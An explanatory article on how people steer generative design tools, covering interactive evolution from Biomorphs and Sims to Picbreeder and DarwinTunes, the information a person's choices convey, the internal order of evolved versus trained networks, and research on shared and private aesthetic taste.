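# Human control and aesthetic judgement in generative design tools

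## What does a human in the loop do in a generative tool?

A generative design tool is a program that produces many candidate designs and leaves at least part of the judging to a person. A candidate is a single output, such as an image, a bench, a game level or a few bars of music. Such tools go back at least to the Biomorphs, branching figures that Richard Dawkins bred on a computer screen in 1986, and now include image models that work from written prompts. People commonly say that such a tool has a "human in the loop", meaning that the process cannot continue or finish without some human input. Tools vary a good deal in what input they need and how much it determines the result.

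### Nine lamps

Suppose a tool for designing table lamps shows nine lamps on a screen. A person clicks on two of them, and the tool replaces all nine with new lamps that resemble the chosen pair. The person repeats this until one lamp is good enough to keep. *On Mixed-Initiative Content Creation for Video Games* (Lai, Leymarie and Latham, 2022), a survey of tools in which people and programs share the work, describes a 1991 interface that also offered nine forms at a time.

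The terms for what happens between two clicks come from biology, and *Artificial Evolution for Computer Graphics* (Sims, 1991) gives the standard definitions. The program stores each lamp as a list of numbers (here four, each between 0 and 1), which is called the genotype, and the lamp shown on the screen is called the phenotype. The person judges the phenotypes without needing to see the numbers, while the program alters the genotypes without evaluating how the lamps look.

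Two operations turn the chosen pair into new lamps. Crossover mixes the parents. In the version Sims used most, the program copies each number from one parent or the other with equal probability. Mutation then adds a random amount to some of the numbers.

| | Height | Shade width | Stem bend | Warmth of light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp A | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Lamp B | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
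| Child after crossover | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Same child after mutation | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 |

Crossover alone can give 2⁴ = 16 different lamps from two parents with four numbers each. Mutation supplies values that neither parent had. Sims gave each number a probability *m* of changing and drew the change at random between −*d* and *d*. Useful settings were *m* = 0.2 and *d* = 0.4, much higher than in nature. At those settings, a four-number lamp has a 0.8⁴ chance, about 41%, of not mutating, so about five lamps in a batch of nine would have at least one change.

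The selector is the person or program that decides which candidates survive. In ordinary evolutionary search, the selector is a program that scores every candidate with a formula called a fitness function. In the lamp tool, a person chooses without a formula, which researchers call interactive evolution. Interactive searches are smaller, partly because a person has to look at every candidate. Genetic algorithms with computed scores usually keep 100 to 1,000 candidates or more, whereas Sims kept 20 to 40 and chose only one or two parents in each round.

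In each round the person picks two lamps from nine, which gives 36 possible choices. Somebody else decided which features of the lamps could vary. No sequence of clicks will lead to a lamp with two shades, because no number in the genotype stands for a second shade. Sims recognised this limit in any fixed set of parameters, and avoided it by storing images as mathematical expressions that could grow longer as they mutated. But the expressions still drew on a list of functions that Sims had picked.

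### Six jobs

At least two people therefore shaped the finished lamp: the person who clicked and the person who decided to represent a lamp with four numbers. It helps to divide the work further.

| Job | What the person does in the lamp tool | What others, or the program, may still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | Asks for a cheap reading lamp | Which shapes are possible, and which of them meets the goal |
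| Defining the space | Chooses the numbers that describe a lamp and their limits | What the lamp is for, and which one wins |
| Generating | Draws a new lamp and adds it to the nine | Whether that lamp survives |
| Selecting | Clicks on two lamps | Which nine lamps appear |
| Editing | Straightens one lamp's stem by hand | Which lamp the editing starts from |
| Approving | Signs off one finished lamp | Everything except the yes or no |

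*The Prompt Artists* (2023), a paper on people who make images with text prompts, cites a framework that divides the process into seven actions: ideate, constrain, produce, suggest, select, assess and adapt. Deterding, Hook and Fiebrink (2017), in *Mixed-Initiative Creative Interfaces*, instead place tools on a line. It runs from tools where the person creates and the computer is an instrument to tools where the computer creates and the person is the audience, with the two taking turns in between. The line is useful for rough comparison, but two tools at the same point can give the person quite different work. One might let people define the space but choose nothing, while another might let them choose but not define the space.

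Selecting and setting the goal are the easiest pair to confuse, since both express a preference. *Boosting Computational Creativity with Human Interaction* distinguishes judging the outputs directly, as users of the image-breeding site Picbreeder do, from customising the method of evaluation, for instance by choosing which computed qualities count towards the score. Clicking on a tall lamp selects that lamp, while telling the program to favour height changes how it treats every lamp from then on.

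A company could truthfully describe the person in any row of the table as the human in its loop. *Humanwashing* (2026), which criticises such claims, quotes a typical definition that requires human input only "at some level" and dismisses it as practically meaningless. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) propose a stricter, causal test. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an output without their contribution, and only *on* the loop if the process runs by default and they can step in to prevent or change the result.

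The lamp tool makes no new lamps unless the user clicks, but user input is optional in the car-design tool that Walton, Evans and colleagues (2024) released to the public and describe in *Does mapping elites illuminate search spaces?*. An evolutionary algorithm designs small two-dimensional cars, simulates each for 30 seconds and scores it by the distance it travels. Users may edit cars, mark some as parents or build their own, but by default the next round starts without them. The researchers recorded 808 sessions, and half of the participants only watched the cars evolve. Some may never have seen the controls, because a few browsers hid them.

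The test is easy to pass, however. Anyone whose signature is required is a gate, even if they never refuse to sign, and Baum and Laux say explicitly that a routine sign-off counts. They distinguish holding this causal position from having the capacity, information and authority to use it well.

Their test also applies only to a system in operation. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) extends the loop to a system's whole life, including the people who define requirements, design the interaction, and train and evaluate the model, as well as those with the final power to override. By that definition, the programmer who settled on four numbers is in the loop too. This recognises the programmer's large influence on the lamps, but it makes the phrase a poor guide to who can still change a particular lamp. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in the law review article *Humans in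 the Loop*, list purposes for having a person in the loop, which range from correcting errors and bias to accountability and include a category they call "warm body" roles.

### Four forms of shared control

Once a tool is running, the person's work is usually selecting and editing. Walton and colleagues, drawing on the survey by Lai and colleagues, describe four forms of this work.

Walton and colleagues define grading as a person rating every design the algorithm generates. Their example is a tool for designing benches, in which an evolutionary algorithm starts from a computed score, shows a designer the ten best benches of each generation, and adds the designer's marks to the score for later generations. This example only partly fits their definition, because the scoring formula rejects most of the benches before the designer sees any.

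Ranking requires less of the person, who puts a set of designs in order of preference without saying how good each one is. The program works out a numerical measure from the order. One such tool made maps for strategy games and built a model of the designer's preferences from each ranking. Lai and colleagues report that in nearly all of its developers' tests, ranking produced good maps in fewer rounds than picking favourites did. Those tests used simulated users, though, so they did not account for people getting bored or changing their minds.

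A person can also override the algorithm by locking or editing parts of a design that the program must then leave alone. In Tanagra, a tool for designing levels in side-scrolling platform games, the designer locks part of the level and the program rebuilds the surroundings so that a player can still get through. Overriding addresses a complaint Lai and colleagues found about several tools, that designers could not control the results precisely enough to get what they had in mind.

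The remaining form is mutant shopping, a term from *Casual Creators*, a 2015 paper by Compton and Mateas on tools that people use for the pleasure of making things. The program shows a set of candidates, and the person browses them and takes or adapts whatever appeals. An evolutionary dungeon designer for games breeds its suggestions against computed scores, then offers them in this way. The lamp tool is also mutant shopping, except that the person cannot adapt anything. Tools often mix the forms. The dungeon designer later gained a way to lock parts of the map, and users of another tool, for *Super Mario Bros* and *Zelda* levels, preferred having both sliders and suggestions to having either alone.

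The four forms differ in how much a person can express in one round. With nine lamps, there are 36 ways to pick two, 362,880 ways to rank them all and, on paper, a billion ways to mark each out of ten. The last figure greatly overstates what people can express, since nobody's marks are that exact. The interactive-evolution researcher Hideyuki Takagi, whom Lai and colleagues quote, pointed out that people cannot tell 62 from 63 on a hundred-point scale. Finer answers also take longer to give, and people get tired.

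Walton and colleagues leave out two techniques from the survey. In the shooting game *Galactic Arms Race*, a weapon's fitness depends on how often players fire it, so they select weapons simply by playing. In the other technique, "Fire & Forget", the user enters some settings and takes whatever comes out, as when a player sets up a new world in *Civilization IV*. Lai and colleagues do not count this as shared initiative, even if the user can press the button again, because the program does not keep the previous result for anyone to respond to.

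### Looks, function, safety and cost

People remain in these loops largely because nobody has a formula they trust for judging looks. If they had one, a program could apply it as a fitness function without help. Sims had the user supply the fitness because he considered aesthetic success difficult to measure automatically. In *Genetic Images*, Sims (1993) writes that the computer can only experiment at random and has no sense of aesthetics, so the viewers have to provide one. Compton and Mateas write that when an object's role is purely aesthetic, the user glances at it and has an opinion at once. Writing down the rule behind that opinion is much harder, since someone who points to a lamp within seconds may have no idea whether they chose it for its proportions or its colour. This account comes from the experience of people who build such tools rather than from an experiment, but it matches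 how the tools work.

A program can compute some aspects of appearance. Lai and colleagues describe a series of projects that evolved spaceships for games using seven such measures, including symmetry, simplicity, jaggedness and how well the hull fits inside a triangle. The program can't compute from the ships alone how much a given person cares about jaggedness, but one of the projects inferred such preferences from which ship a user picked and which they passed over. A person therefore has to be involved at some point, though perhaps not in every choice. As Sims noted, when success depends on opinion there is no single best design, and two people who start from the same nine lamps can end with different ones without either having made a mistake.

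Function, unlike looks, does not depend on who is judging. Whether a lamp tips over, whether its shade scorches and what it costs to make are facts about the object, and a glance at a picture is a poor way to establish them. Compton and Mateas make the same distinction. To judge qualities other than looks, they write, users must either imagine the consequences, which is slow and error-prone, or have the program simulate them.

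In the car study, Walton and colleagues also ran a laboratory session in which 12 participants could judge suggested cars by both appearance and score. Seven explained how they chose. Six considered the score and two considered appearance, so at least one used both. One participant, who liked to choose by instinct, found that cars matching a first idea of how a car should look tended to perform worse. The same participant described judging the suggestions as "simply looking for the highest values". This was sensible because the task was to travel far, but a sorting routine could have done the same, so the participant added no judgement at that point.

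Tool builders therefore tend to have the software handle function instead of leaving it to the person's choice. They may limit what the tool can produce, as Compton and Mateas did with a pendant designer that made only shapes a cheap 3D printer could print. They may filter the designs, as the last of the spaceship projects did when it rejected hulls that would not work in the game before scoring the rest for looks. Or they may combine everything into one score, as the bench tool did with structural strength, material use and the designer's own marks. All of these methods spare the person a judgement that people make badly, but they also mean that the person may never see the designs that failed or learn that there was a test.

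*A Systematic Review of Human-AI Co-Creativity* (Singh, Hindriks and colleagues, 2025) covers 62 papers on systems for artistic work. It defines "full control" as being able to alter or remove anything the AI contributes, and "limited control" as working within boundaries the AI has set. Its example of limited control is a writing tool that offers five ways to continue a story and allows no others. The lamp tool also gives limited control, because although a lamp appears only after a click, every lamp comes from a space that somebody else laid out. This leaves open whether holding one of the six jobs gives a person control over the outcome or only a part in producing it.

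## How does interactive evolution let a person steer by choosing?

Interactive evolution gives a person the job of selecting and often no other, so it is a good place to find out how much control choosing brings on its own. The lamp tool was a small example. The general procedure runs as follows:

1. Initialise: the program creates a first set of genotypes, usually at random.
2. Render: it turns each genotype into a picture, a sound or an object on the screen.
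3. Choose parents: the person picks one or more candidates, or in some tools gives each a mark.
4. Mutate and cross: the program makes new genotypes by mutation, and by crossover if there is more than one parent.
5. Repeat: the new genotypes replace the old ones, and the program returns to step 2.
6. Stop: the person keeps a candidate, or gives up.

Steps 2 to 4 make up one generation. The person acts only in steps 3 and 6 and never has to explain a choice. In *Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, a survey of about 250 papers, Takagi (2001) describes the loop as a link between two spaces. The program searches a space of genotypes, while the person works in a "psychological" space, judging how far each candidate is from what they want. The person's choices are the program's only source of information about that second space.

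Interactive evolution can work even when a person's judgements are somewhat imprecise. People's standards drift during a session, but Takagi reports simulations, based on fluctuations measured in real people, in which the drift hardly affected the search. The search also only has to reach an area rather than a single point, because if a person cannot tell two candidates apart, either will do.

### From Biomorphs to Sims

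Takagi traces research on interactive evolution back to Dawkins's Biomorphs of 1986. The program drew a branching figure by applying one rule repeatedly, and the genes set the number and angles of the branches. The user chose a figure, the program mutated its genes, and after enough rounds insect-like forms appeared. The user only chose the parent. Dawkins had fixed the branching rule beforehand, and the program had no crossover, so a user who liked two figures could not combine them.

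The computer scientist Stephen Todd and the artist William Latham built Mutator at IBM in 1989 to breed three-dimensional sculptural forms. Latham helped define the family of forms and then chose which ones to breed. Takagi lists cartoon faces, screen savers, music and financial planning among Mutator's other uses.

The mathematical expressions behind the images that Sims evolved in 1991 could grow, so a run of choices could change what kind of image appeared as well as its proportions. Sims also bred moving pictures by adding time to the expressions as a variable. The user still steered by clicking on preferred pictures, much as with the Biomorphs, but could now reach a wider range of images.

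### Fatigue

Takagi calls human fatigue the method's biggest remaining problem. A person working with a tireless computer can usually manage 10 or 20 generations at most. Fatigue also limits the size of each generation. A screen fits only so many pictures, while sounds and films have to play one after another, so the user must compare them from memory.

Tool builders can make each judgement easier. Takagi describes replacing fine rating scales with five or seven levels, which significantly reduced fatigue in a test with users. Coarser ratings give the program less information, but in simulations the loss became significant only after several tens or hundreds of generations, long after a real user would have stopped. Tools can also ask for fewer judgements by predicting some of the answers with a statistical model, which a later section covers, or by showing only a small part of a large population.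 Quiroz, Louis and colleagues found in *Reducing User Fatigue in Interactive Genetic Algorithms by Evaluation of Population Subsets* that the second method could cut evaluations tenfold.

Twenty generations can be more than enough when the search space is small. In one project in Takagi's survey, children chose among nine Lego robots, looking for interesting movements, and got them after five to seven generations. In another, professional tasters in Berlin tried to match a target coffee by mixing five kinds of bean, and ended with a blend they could not distinguish from it. The search space for the blend is small because the five shares must add up to one, which leaves only four free numbers.

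Results were more mixed in a lighting experiment from the same survey, in which participants adjusted three lights around a computer-generated woman to create a particular impression, such as the debut of an actress who plays villains. They worked either by hand or by choosing among evolved versions. Choosing helped people with little or no experience of lighting design but brought experienced designers no significant benefit. Takagi attributes this to experienced designers having explicit intentions and going straight to them, while amateurs proceed by trial and error anyway. Choosing seems to substitute for skill with the controls, so it is less useful to someone who has both a plan and the skill to carry it out.

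### How much can twenty choices specify?

A person can give the program only a limited amount of information by clicking. In information theory, a bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Picking one image out of 15 conveys at most log₂(15), or about 3.9 bits, so 20 rounds convey at most about 78 bits.

| What the person does each round | Possible answers | Bits per round, at most | Bits in 20 rounds, at most |
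|---|---|---|---|
| Picks one of nine lamps | 9 | 3.2 | 63 |
| Picks one of 15 images | 15 | 3.9 | 78 |
| Picks two of nine lamps | 36 | 5.2 | 103 |
| Picks any number from one to 14 of 15 images | 32,766 | 15.0 | 300 |

Real choices convey less than the maximum, which requires every answer to be equally likely beforehand. If one image is so much better that nine in ten users would pick it, the click conveys less than one bit.

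Design spaces are enormous by comparison. *Picbreeder* (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011) cites a calculation by Jon McCormack, who works on evolutionary art, that there are about 9.5 × 10^1,444,943 possible images of 500 by 400 pixels in 24-bit colour. Specifying one of them takes 200,000 × 24 = 4.8 million bits, and 78 bits is about one sixty-thousandth of that.

The person's clicks can therefore determine very little of the finished image. Much of the rest comes from the encoding, which determines what sort of image is likely to appear, and some comes from chance, which adds details the person did not ask for but is happy to accept. A small number of choices can still be enough, because a person seldom wants one exact image. If one design in a million would please them, finding one takes about 20 bits of information, or just over five rounds of ideal choices. Actual sessions take longer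 because fifteen offspring of the same parents look alike and cover only a small part of the space of possible designs, so the best of them may still be far from anything the person wants.

A person who wants something rarer has to make more choices than fatigue allows, or build on choices that other people have already made.

### Picbreeder

Picbreeder was a website, open to the public from August 2007, where visitors bred pictures and could build on those bred by others. It showed 15 images at a time. The user selected between one and 14 of them, pressed a button to produce the next generation, and repeated this until an image seemed good enough to publish. An advanced mode added controls including a slider for the size of mutations, a button for going back a generation, and a choice between evolving the colours and evolving the structure.

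The genotype of each picture was a small network called a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN). Its inputs are a pixel's horizontal coordinate *x*, vertical coordinate *y* and distance from the centre, and its outputs are that pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Each node in between multiplies its inputs by their connection weights, adds them up and applies a simple function such as a sine or a Gaussian (a bell-shaped curve). Running the network once for every pixel draws the whole picture.

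These functions give the pictures their regularity. A Gaussian node that receives only *x* gives the same value at *x* = 0.5 as at *x* = −0.5, so its pattern is mirrored left to right. Any node whose only input is this node will be symmetrical too. A sine node makes stripes, and the sum of the two makes stripes that vary from place to place. Secretan and colleagues chose the functions to capture regularities common in nature and say they intended no aesthetic bias, but they acknowledge that their choice favours some patterns over others.

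An algorithm called NEAT (neuroevolution of augmenting topologies) mutated and crossed the networks. It starts with very small networks. Most mutations adjust the weights, but occasionally one adds a node or a connection, which gives later mutations something new to vary. NEAT also numbers each new gene when it first appears, so it can line up matching parts of two networks before crossing them. A picture can therefore gain detail over many generations while keeping the structure it already has.

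To address fatigue, Picbreeder let any user branch from a published image, continuing its evolution on a separate line while leaving the original unchanged. In one example from Secretan and colleagues, a user took 40 generations to evolve a landscape from a random start. Branching from an existing landscape produced a new one in 14 generations, because the shoreline, skyline and general layout were already there.

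Secretan and colleagues report that users published over 7,000 images (over 7,500 by August 2010) from over 140,000 combined generations. Users made 88% of the images by branching from an earlier one. The average published image took about 20 generations in its final session, in line with Takagi's limit, but about 151 in total, counting those of the images it descended from. Of the 763 image series that users rated most highly, only 2% took 20 generations or fewer from the beginning.

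The average published image came from a network with about 147 connections, each with its own weight. One person's 78 bits, spread over those weights, come to about half a bit each, which is too little even to settle whether each weight is positive or negative. With the extra generations, 151 in all, one pick per round could supply up to 590 bits, or four per weight. But the user who publishes an image has typically made only about an eighth of the choices behind it. That user had full control over the final choices but, apart from deciding where to start, none over the earlier ones.

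In Picbreeder, the CPPNs made patterns likely, and people picked out the ones that looked like something. Secretan and colleagues also made a set of images by selecting parents at random for similar numbers of generations. These images had more structure than random pixels, but did not resemble anything familiar, whereas Picbreeder's users most often tagged theirs with words such as "face", "eye" and "alien". The comparison is informal, since it rests on a few sample pictures and the researchers' own judgement, but the difference is large.

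However, images that had gone through more rounds of choosing were hardly better liked. The correlation between an image's total number of generations and its average rating was only 0.088. Secretan and colleagues compare this to traditional art, where audiences still admire the *Mona Lisa* as much as newer work.

The researchers also acknowledge Picbreeder's failures. The site had almost 90,000 visits, but most visitors showed little interest in evolving anything, and only slightly over 500 people registered. One user published more than 2,500 images, about a third of the total, and the ten most productive users made over half of the top-rated ones. The researchers contributed 827 images themselves. They conclude that Picbreeder, and interactive evolution in general, could not yet match expert practitioners. A free website for breeding pictures is bound to attract idle visitors, so the low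 interest is weak evidence of how well the method works for those who persist. The gap in quality is a more serious weakness, since it remained after some users had put in a great deal of work.

### Pooling the votes

Branching lets users who disagree take the same picture in different directions. The alternative is to combine everyone's opinions into a single line of evolution. The Living Image Project did this with pictures from a NEAT-based program like Picbreeder's, producing a new generation after every 300 votes. Secretan and colleagues report that it had reached generation 25 after 14 months and 8,346 votes. They add that voters had no way to coordinate their choices and so could hardly steer towards a recognisable form.

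DarwinTunes tried pooling on a larger scale, with music. *Evolution of music by public choice* (MacCallum, Mauch and colleagues, 2012) describes a population of short audio loops that evolved for 2,513 generations under the ratings of 6,931 listeners. Inside Science reported that the program held 100 loops at any time. Listeners heard them in batches of 20 and rated each on a five-point scale from "I can't stand it!" to "I love it!". According to Imperial College London's *On the origin of music by means of natural selection*, the program then paired the ten best loops in a batch to produce 20 new ones, which replaced the batch.

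In a separate experiment, volunteers consistently preferred the more evolved music loops, even though they did not know which generation each loop came from. Scientific American's *How Listeners Shape the Evolution of Music* reported that appeal rose for about 600 generations and then levelled off. The roughly 1,900 further generations of voting therefore improved the music little.

One might suppose that the listeners had run out of preferences, or that their tastes cancelled out. MacCallum and colleagues instead attribute most of the standstill to a fall in how faithfully loops passed on their qualities. They used the Price equation, a general formula that splits evolutionary change into two parts:

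Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*)/w̄ + E(*w*Δ*z*)/w̄

Here *z* is a loop's appeal, *w* is its number of offspring, and Δ*z* is its offspring's appeal minus its own. A bar marks an average, and E is the average over all loops. The first term measures how strongly the listeners favoured good loops, and the second measures how much appeal was gained or lost in copying. Suppose the average loop scores 3.0 and the chosen parents average 3.4. If the offspring average 0.4 lower than their parents, the loss in copying cancels the gain from the listeners' choices, and the next generation is back at 3.0.

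The biologist Chris Adami, whose commentary the BEACON Center summarised, suggested that the appealing loops combined clear chords with complex rhythms, and that crossover was probably breaking up these combinations. If so, the listeners were still choosing well, but the program had stopped turning their choices into better music. The same thing could happen to a person using a lamp tool alone, and they could not tell from the screen whether the problem was their own taste or the program.

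Individual listeners also steered very little. Inside Science reports 85,533 ratings and 50,480 loops, which is about 12 ratings per listener, less than a single batch, and fewer than two ratings per loop. A listener who hates accordions, to use Inside Science's example, could mark down every loop that sounded like one and still find more in the next batch. In Picbreeder, a user could instead start a branch without the feature they disliked.

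According to *From Beethoven to Beyoncé*, a later review of the debate, Claidière, Kirby and Sperber (2012) replied to the DarwinTunes paper by stressing that real music evolves through guided changes, not random mutation. A musician who likes a tune except for its ending can rewrite the ending, but a DarwinTunes listener had to wait for a mutation to change it, and the next vote might remove the result.

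### Breeding without a target

Picbreeder's users had no assignment. Some set out to make a particular thing, such as an insect, but others followed whatever looked interesting, and the site kept every published image whether or not it was popular. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) attribute much of Picbreeder's success to this freedom. They imagine a user who is breeding an egg, notices that one of the offspring looks like a teapot, and starts breeding teapots instead. A program that scored images by their resemblance to an egg would discard the teapot, and one that scored them by their resemblance to a teapot from the start might never have kept the egg that led to it.

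The ancestors of a good image often look nothing like it, so choosing images for their resemblance to a target is a poor way to reach it. The Picbreeder records are consistent with this. Top-rated images had more top-rated offspring on average than other images (0.37 against 0.09), but Secretan and colleagues found that most top-rated images did not have a top-rated parent. Breeding only from top-rated images would have lost many of them.

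Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley tested the idea more directly in 2011. They ran the same kind of evolution with images that Picbreeder's users had discovered as targets, replacing the users' choices with a computed score for resemblance. The search could not reliably reproduce the images, although the same algorithm had made them in Picbreeder. Kumar and colleagues report that when such a search did reach an image, the network that produced it had significantly more nodes and connections than the original network.

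The computed search had a harder task than Picbreeder's users. It had to produce one particular skull or butterfly, while they could keep any of countless images that appealed to them. A person told to breed that same skull from a random start might well have failed too, so the result is better evidence that fixed targets are hard to reach than that machines search badly. If breeding works best when people are ready to change their minds, it gives them control over the direction of the next step but much less over where they end up. The experienced lighting designers, who already had a result in mind, found it of little use.

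### The same skull, drawn two ways

Kumar and colleagues, including Stanley, who co-created Picbreeder and NEAT, asked whether the way an image is reached affects the network that draws it. They trained new networks to reproduce three Picbreeder images: a skull, a butterfly and an apple. They used stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method in deep learning, which repeatedly adjusts all the weights in whatever direction reduces the error.

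They first tried this on the skull network's original wiring, with its weights reset at random, and all three attempts got stuck. They then rewrote each evolved network as an equivalent one with regular layers, reset the weights again, and trained it for 100,000 steps. This time the copies looked the same as the originals.

The two networks are very different inside. Every node in a CPPN has a value at each pixel, so one can display its output as an image. In the Picbreeder skull, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate nodes correspond to features such as the eyes and the mouth. In the trained copy, the two sides do not match until the final layer. Kumar and colleagues call the copy's organisation a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because the network computes the same thing several times in separate places, and entangled because features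 that should be independent affect one another.

Kumar and colleagues also changed one weight at a time and watched the image. In the Picbreeder skull, one weight opened and closed the mouth and another made the skull wink. In the apple, a single weight swung the stem from side to side. Changing weights in the trained network's skull produced only meaningless distortions. To check whether the trained network was just as orderly, but in combinations of weights that nobody had thought to try, they also moved many weights at once in random directions. They found the same difference.

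Two networks can produce the same picture and yet give the next person very different amounts of control over it, because a mutation is a small random change to the weights. The 15 offspring of the Picbreeder skull would mostly be skulls with different mouths, eyes or outlines, and a person could choose between them for a reason. The offspring of the trained skull would presumably be 15 damaged skulls.

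Human taste is a plausible explanation for the orderly networks, but the comparison cannot establish it, because the two kinds of network differed in much more than who did the selecting. Kumar and colleagues suggest that people are drawn to symmetry and other regularities and so pick them early, and that everything else then builds on them. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th generations, long before anything resembled a skull.

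| Search | What selects | Fixed target | What changes the network | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picbreeder | People | No | NEAT, growing from small networks | Recognisable images, with orderly networks in the three compared |
| Random selection | Chance | No | NEAT | Patterned images that resemble nothing familiar |
| Re-evolving known images | A score for resemblance | Yes | NEAT | Unreliable, with larger networks |
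| The 2025 copies | An error measure | Yes | Gradient descent on a fixed layout | Matching images, with disorderly networks |

The first and last rows differ in selector, target and algorithm, all at once. The third row keeps NEAT and still gives larger networks, which is why Kumar and colleagues suspect that the absence of a target matters more than the algorithm. But that row also both removes the people and adds a target. The second row removes only the people, so it is the best evidence here that human choice produced the recognisable images. It gives no evidence about the order inside the networks, because Secretan and colleagues compared only the pictures.

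Three images are also a small sample, though Kumar and colleagues point to a 2018 study that found similarly orderly networks to be common on Picbreeder. They show that a network can draw a picture perfectly and still be badly organised for changing it, and they raise the possibility that large AI models have the same flaw. They do not claim that Picbreeder's method is better than gradient descent. To isolate the effect of human selection, an experiment would have to keep NEAT, still set no target, and replace only the human selectors with something else that has preferences. Researchers have since begun to do this with AI models. It would be just as informative to have people breed towards a picture that somebody else had chosen.

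## How far can human aesthetic judgement serve as a measure?

In interactive evolution, every click serves as a measurement of how much somebody likes a candidate. Other tools collect marks out of ten, or votes between two images, for the same purpose. A measuring instrument can be biased, like a bathroom scale that reads two kilos high, or inconsistent, like one that shows a different weight each time the same person steps on it. A human judge can have both faults, and differences of taste between judges are a further complication.

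### Shared taste, private taste and noise

Suppose a picture averages 4 out of 7 and one viewer gives it a 7. The viewer may really like it more than other people do, or may have been in a good mood. A single rating can't show which, but a second one a week later helps, because a real preference should outlast a mood.

Hönekopp (2006), in *Once More*, built a method on this idea to study how attractive people find faces. Every judge rated every face twice, a week apart, and the analysis divided each rating into parts:

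rating = overall average + face + judge + (judge × face) + error

The face term is the amount by which a face's average lies above or below that of other faces, and it reflects taste that the judges share. The judge term records how generous a judge is with marks. The judge × face term covers repeatable departures from the average, such as one person's lasting fondness for a face that others find plain, and this is private taste. Error is whatever does not repeat. Hönekopp then estimated how much each term contributed to the variance, a standard measure of spread, and defined a "beholder index":

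*b* = private variance / (private variance + shared variance)

An index of 0 means that all lasting taste is shared, and 1 means that none is.

Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016) applied the method to art in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*. They asked 95 women to rate 100 abstract artworks and 100 male faces. About half of the women rated by their own taste, and the table gives the results for that half.

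| Judges and material | Shared taste | Private taste | Error | Beholder index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hönekopp: 31 judges, 77 white faces | 34.0% | 32.7% | 18.2% | 0.49 |
| Hönekopp: 31 judges and 60 faces, both racially mixed | 26.3% | 33.3% | 21.9% | 0.56 |
| Hönekopp: 100 students, 54 white faces | 32.9% | 25.8% | 19.2% | 0.44 |
| Leder and colleagues: faces | 44.7% | 25.7% | 18.2% | 0.36 |
| Leder and colleagues: abstract art | 15.9% | 46.5% | 22.6% | 0.74 |

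Most of the remaining variance comes from differences in how generously judges mark. The index leaves these out, on the assumption that a low marker merely uses the scale differently. Hönekopp doubted that this was always true, because judges who gave higher marks on average also tended to look at the faces for longer. Counting generosity as private taste raises the index for abstract art to 0.79.

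Private taste matters about as much as shared taste, or somewhat less, when people judge faces, but it accounts for about three quarters of lasting taste in abstract art.

Researchers had often reported much more agreement than this, and Hönekopp explains why. They relied on Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that predicts how closely the average ratings of one group would match those of another group of the same size. With *n* judges whose ratings correlate at *r* on average, and who spread their marks equally widely, it is

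α = *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

An average rating can be very stable and still be a poor guide to any one person's judgement. If the ratings of 80 judges correlate with one another at only *r* = 0.10, alpha is still 0.90, because averaging cancels out most of what is peculiar to each judge. In *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure*, the mean beauty ratings for a set of photographs had a reliability of 0.976, although one participant's ratings correlated with another's at only about 0.40.

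The index also depends heavily on which items people compare. It rose to 0.84 when Hönekopp kept only the faces of middling average appeal, and fell to 0.35 when he kept only the most and least popular ones. Private variance was similar in the two sets (0.64 and 0.68), but shared variance was 0.13 in the first and 1.26 in the second. Design tools tend to show people similar things. For example, nine lamps bred from the same two parents probably have similar average appeal, so a choice among them would mostly express the chooser's taste. People should agree more about a first generation made at random, where some lamps are plainly ugly.

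### From faces to abstract art

*Beauty and the beholder* (Vessel and Rubin, 2010) found high agreement about pictures of real-world scenes but highly individual taste in abstract images made for the study. *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts* (Vessel, Maurer and colleagues, 2018) extended the comparison to five kinds of picture, correlating each person's ratings with the average of everyone else's. *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* (Bruder, Frieler and Larrouy-Maestri, 2024) recalculated these correlations from the published data as 0.85 for faces, 0.60 for landscapes, 0.40 for interior architecture, 0.38 for exterior architecture and 0.31 for artworks. These figures are higher than correlations between two individuals would be, because averaging the other viewers' ratings removes much of their noise.

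Vessel and colleagues proposed that natural things such as faces and landscapes have similar meanings for different people because they matter to everyone in much the same way, whereas buildings and paintings leave more room for personal associations. Bruder and colleagues tested this idea on sound, with 62 listeners and recordings of 22 trained singers. If naturalness produces agreement, listeners should agree most about lullabies, less about pop and least about opera. Instead, they agreed about as much on opera as on lullabies, and less on pop.

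A newer dataset weakens the pattern for pictures too. In *XPASS-Vis* (Hayashi, Takahara and colleagues, 2026), the same 129 people rated art, fashion and landscapes. Agreement between raters was 0.24 for art, 0.19 for fashion and 0.23 for landscapes, so raters agreed no more on landscapes than on art. The landscapes were one-minute clips of walks around the world, which may have differed less in appeal than a set of chosen photographs. By Hönekopp's reasoning, that alone would lower agreement. The raters were also mostly Japanese and Chinese members of one research institution.

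Aesthetic ratings depend on who does the rating. Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, reanalysed ten datasets with about 20,000 raters to find out how people disagree. With faces, people mostly differed in how much weight they gave to the same qualities. With artworks, many people preferred the opposite of what others liked. Among 553 raters of artworks, most of the variation was in how much they preferred abstract or figurative art, and 28% had the opposite preference to the average. Preferences were spread continuously with a single peak, so these raters did not form a separate group. A tool that followed the average of the 553 would have steered more than a quarter of them towards the kind of painting they liked less.

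Higashi then looked at how the raters from XPASS-Vis had judged works from the same art collection. On a stricter test, which counts people whose overall preferences run against the average, the figure was 9.6% in the first group and 3.1% in the second. Higashi could not tell whether culture, age, recruitment or the rating scale caused the difference, so neither figure should be assumed to hold for art in general.

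Private taste seems to come largely from experience. Germine, Russell and colleagues tested twins' face preferences, and Smithsonian Magazine's *What's Beautiful?* reports that the 547 identical pairs shared only about half of their preferences, much as strangers do.

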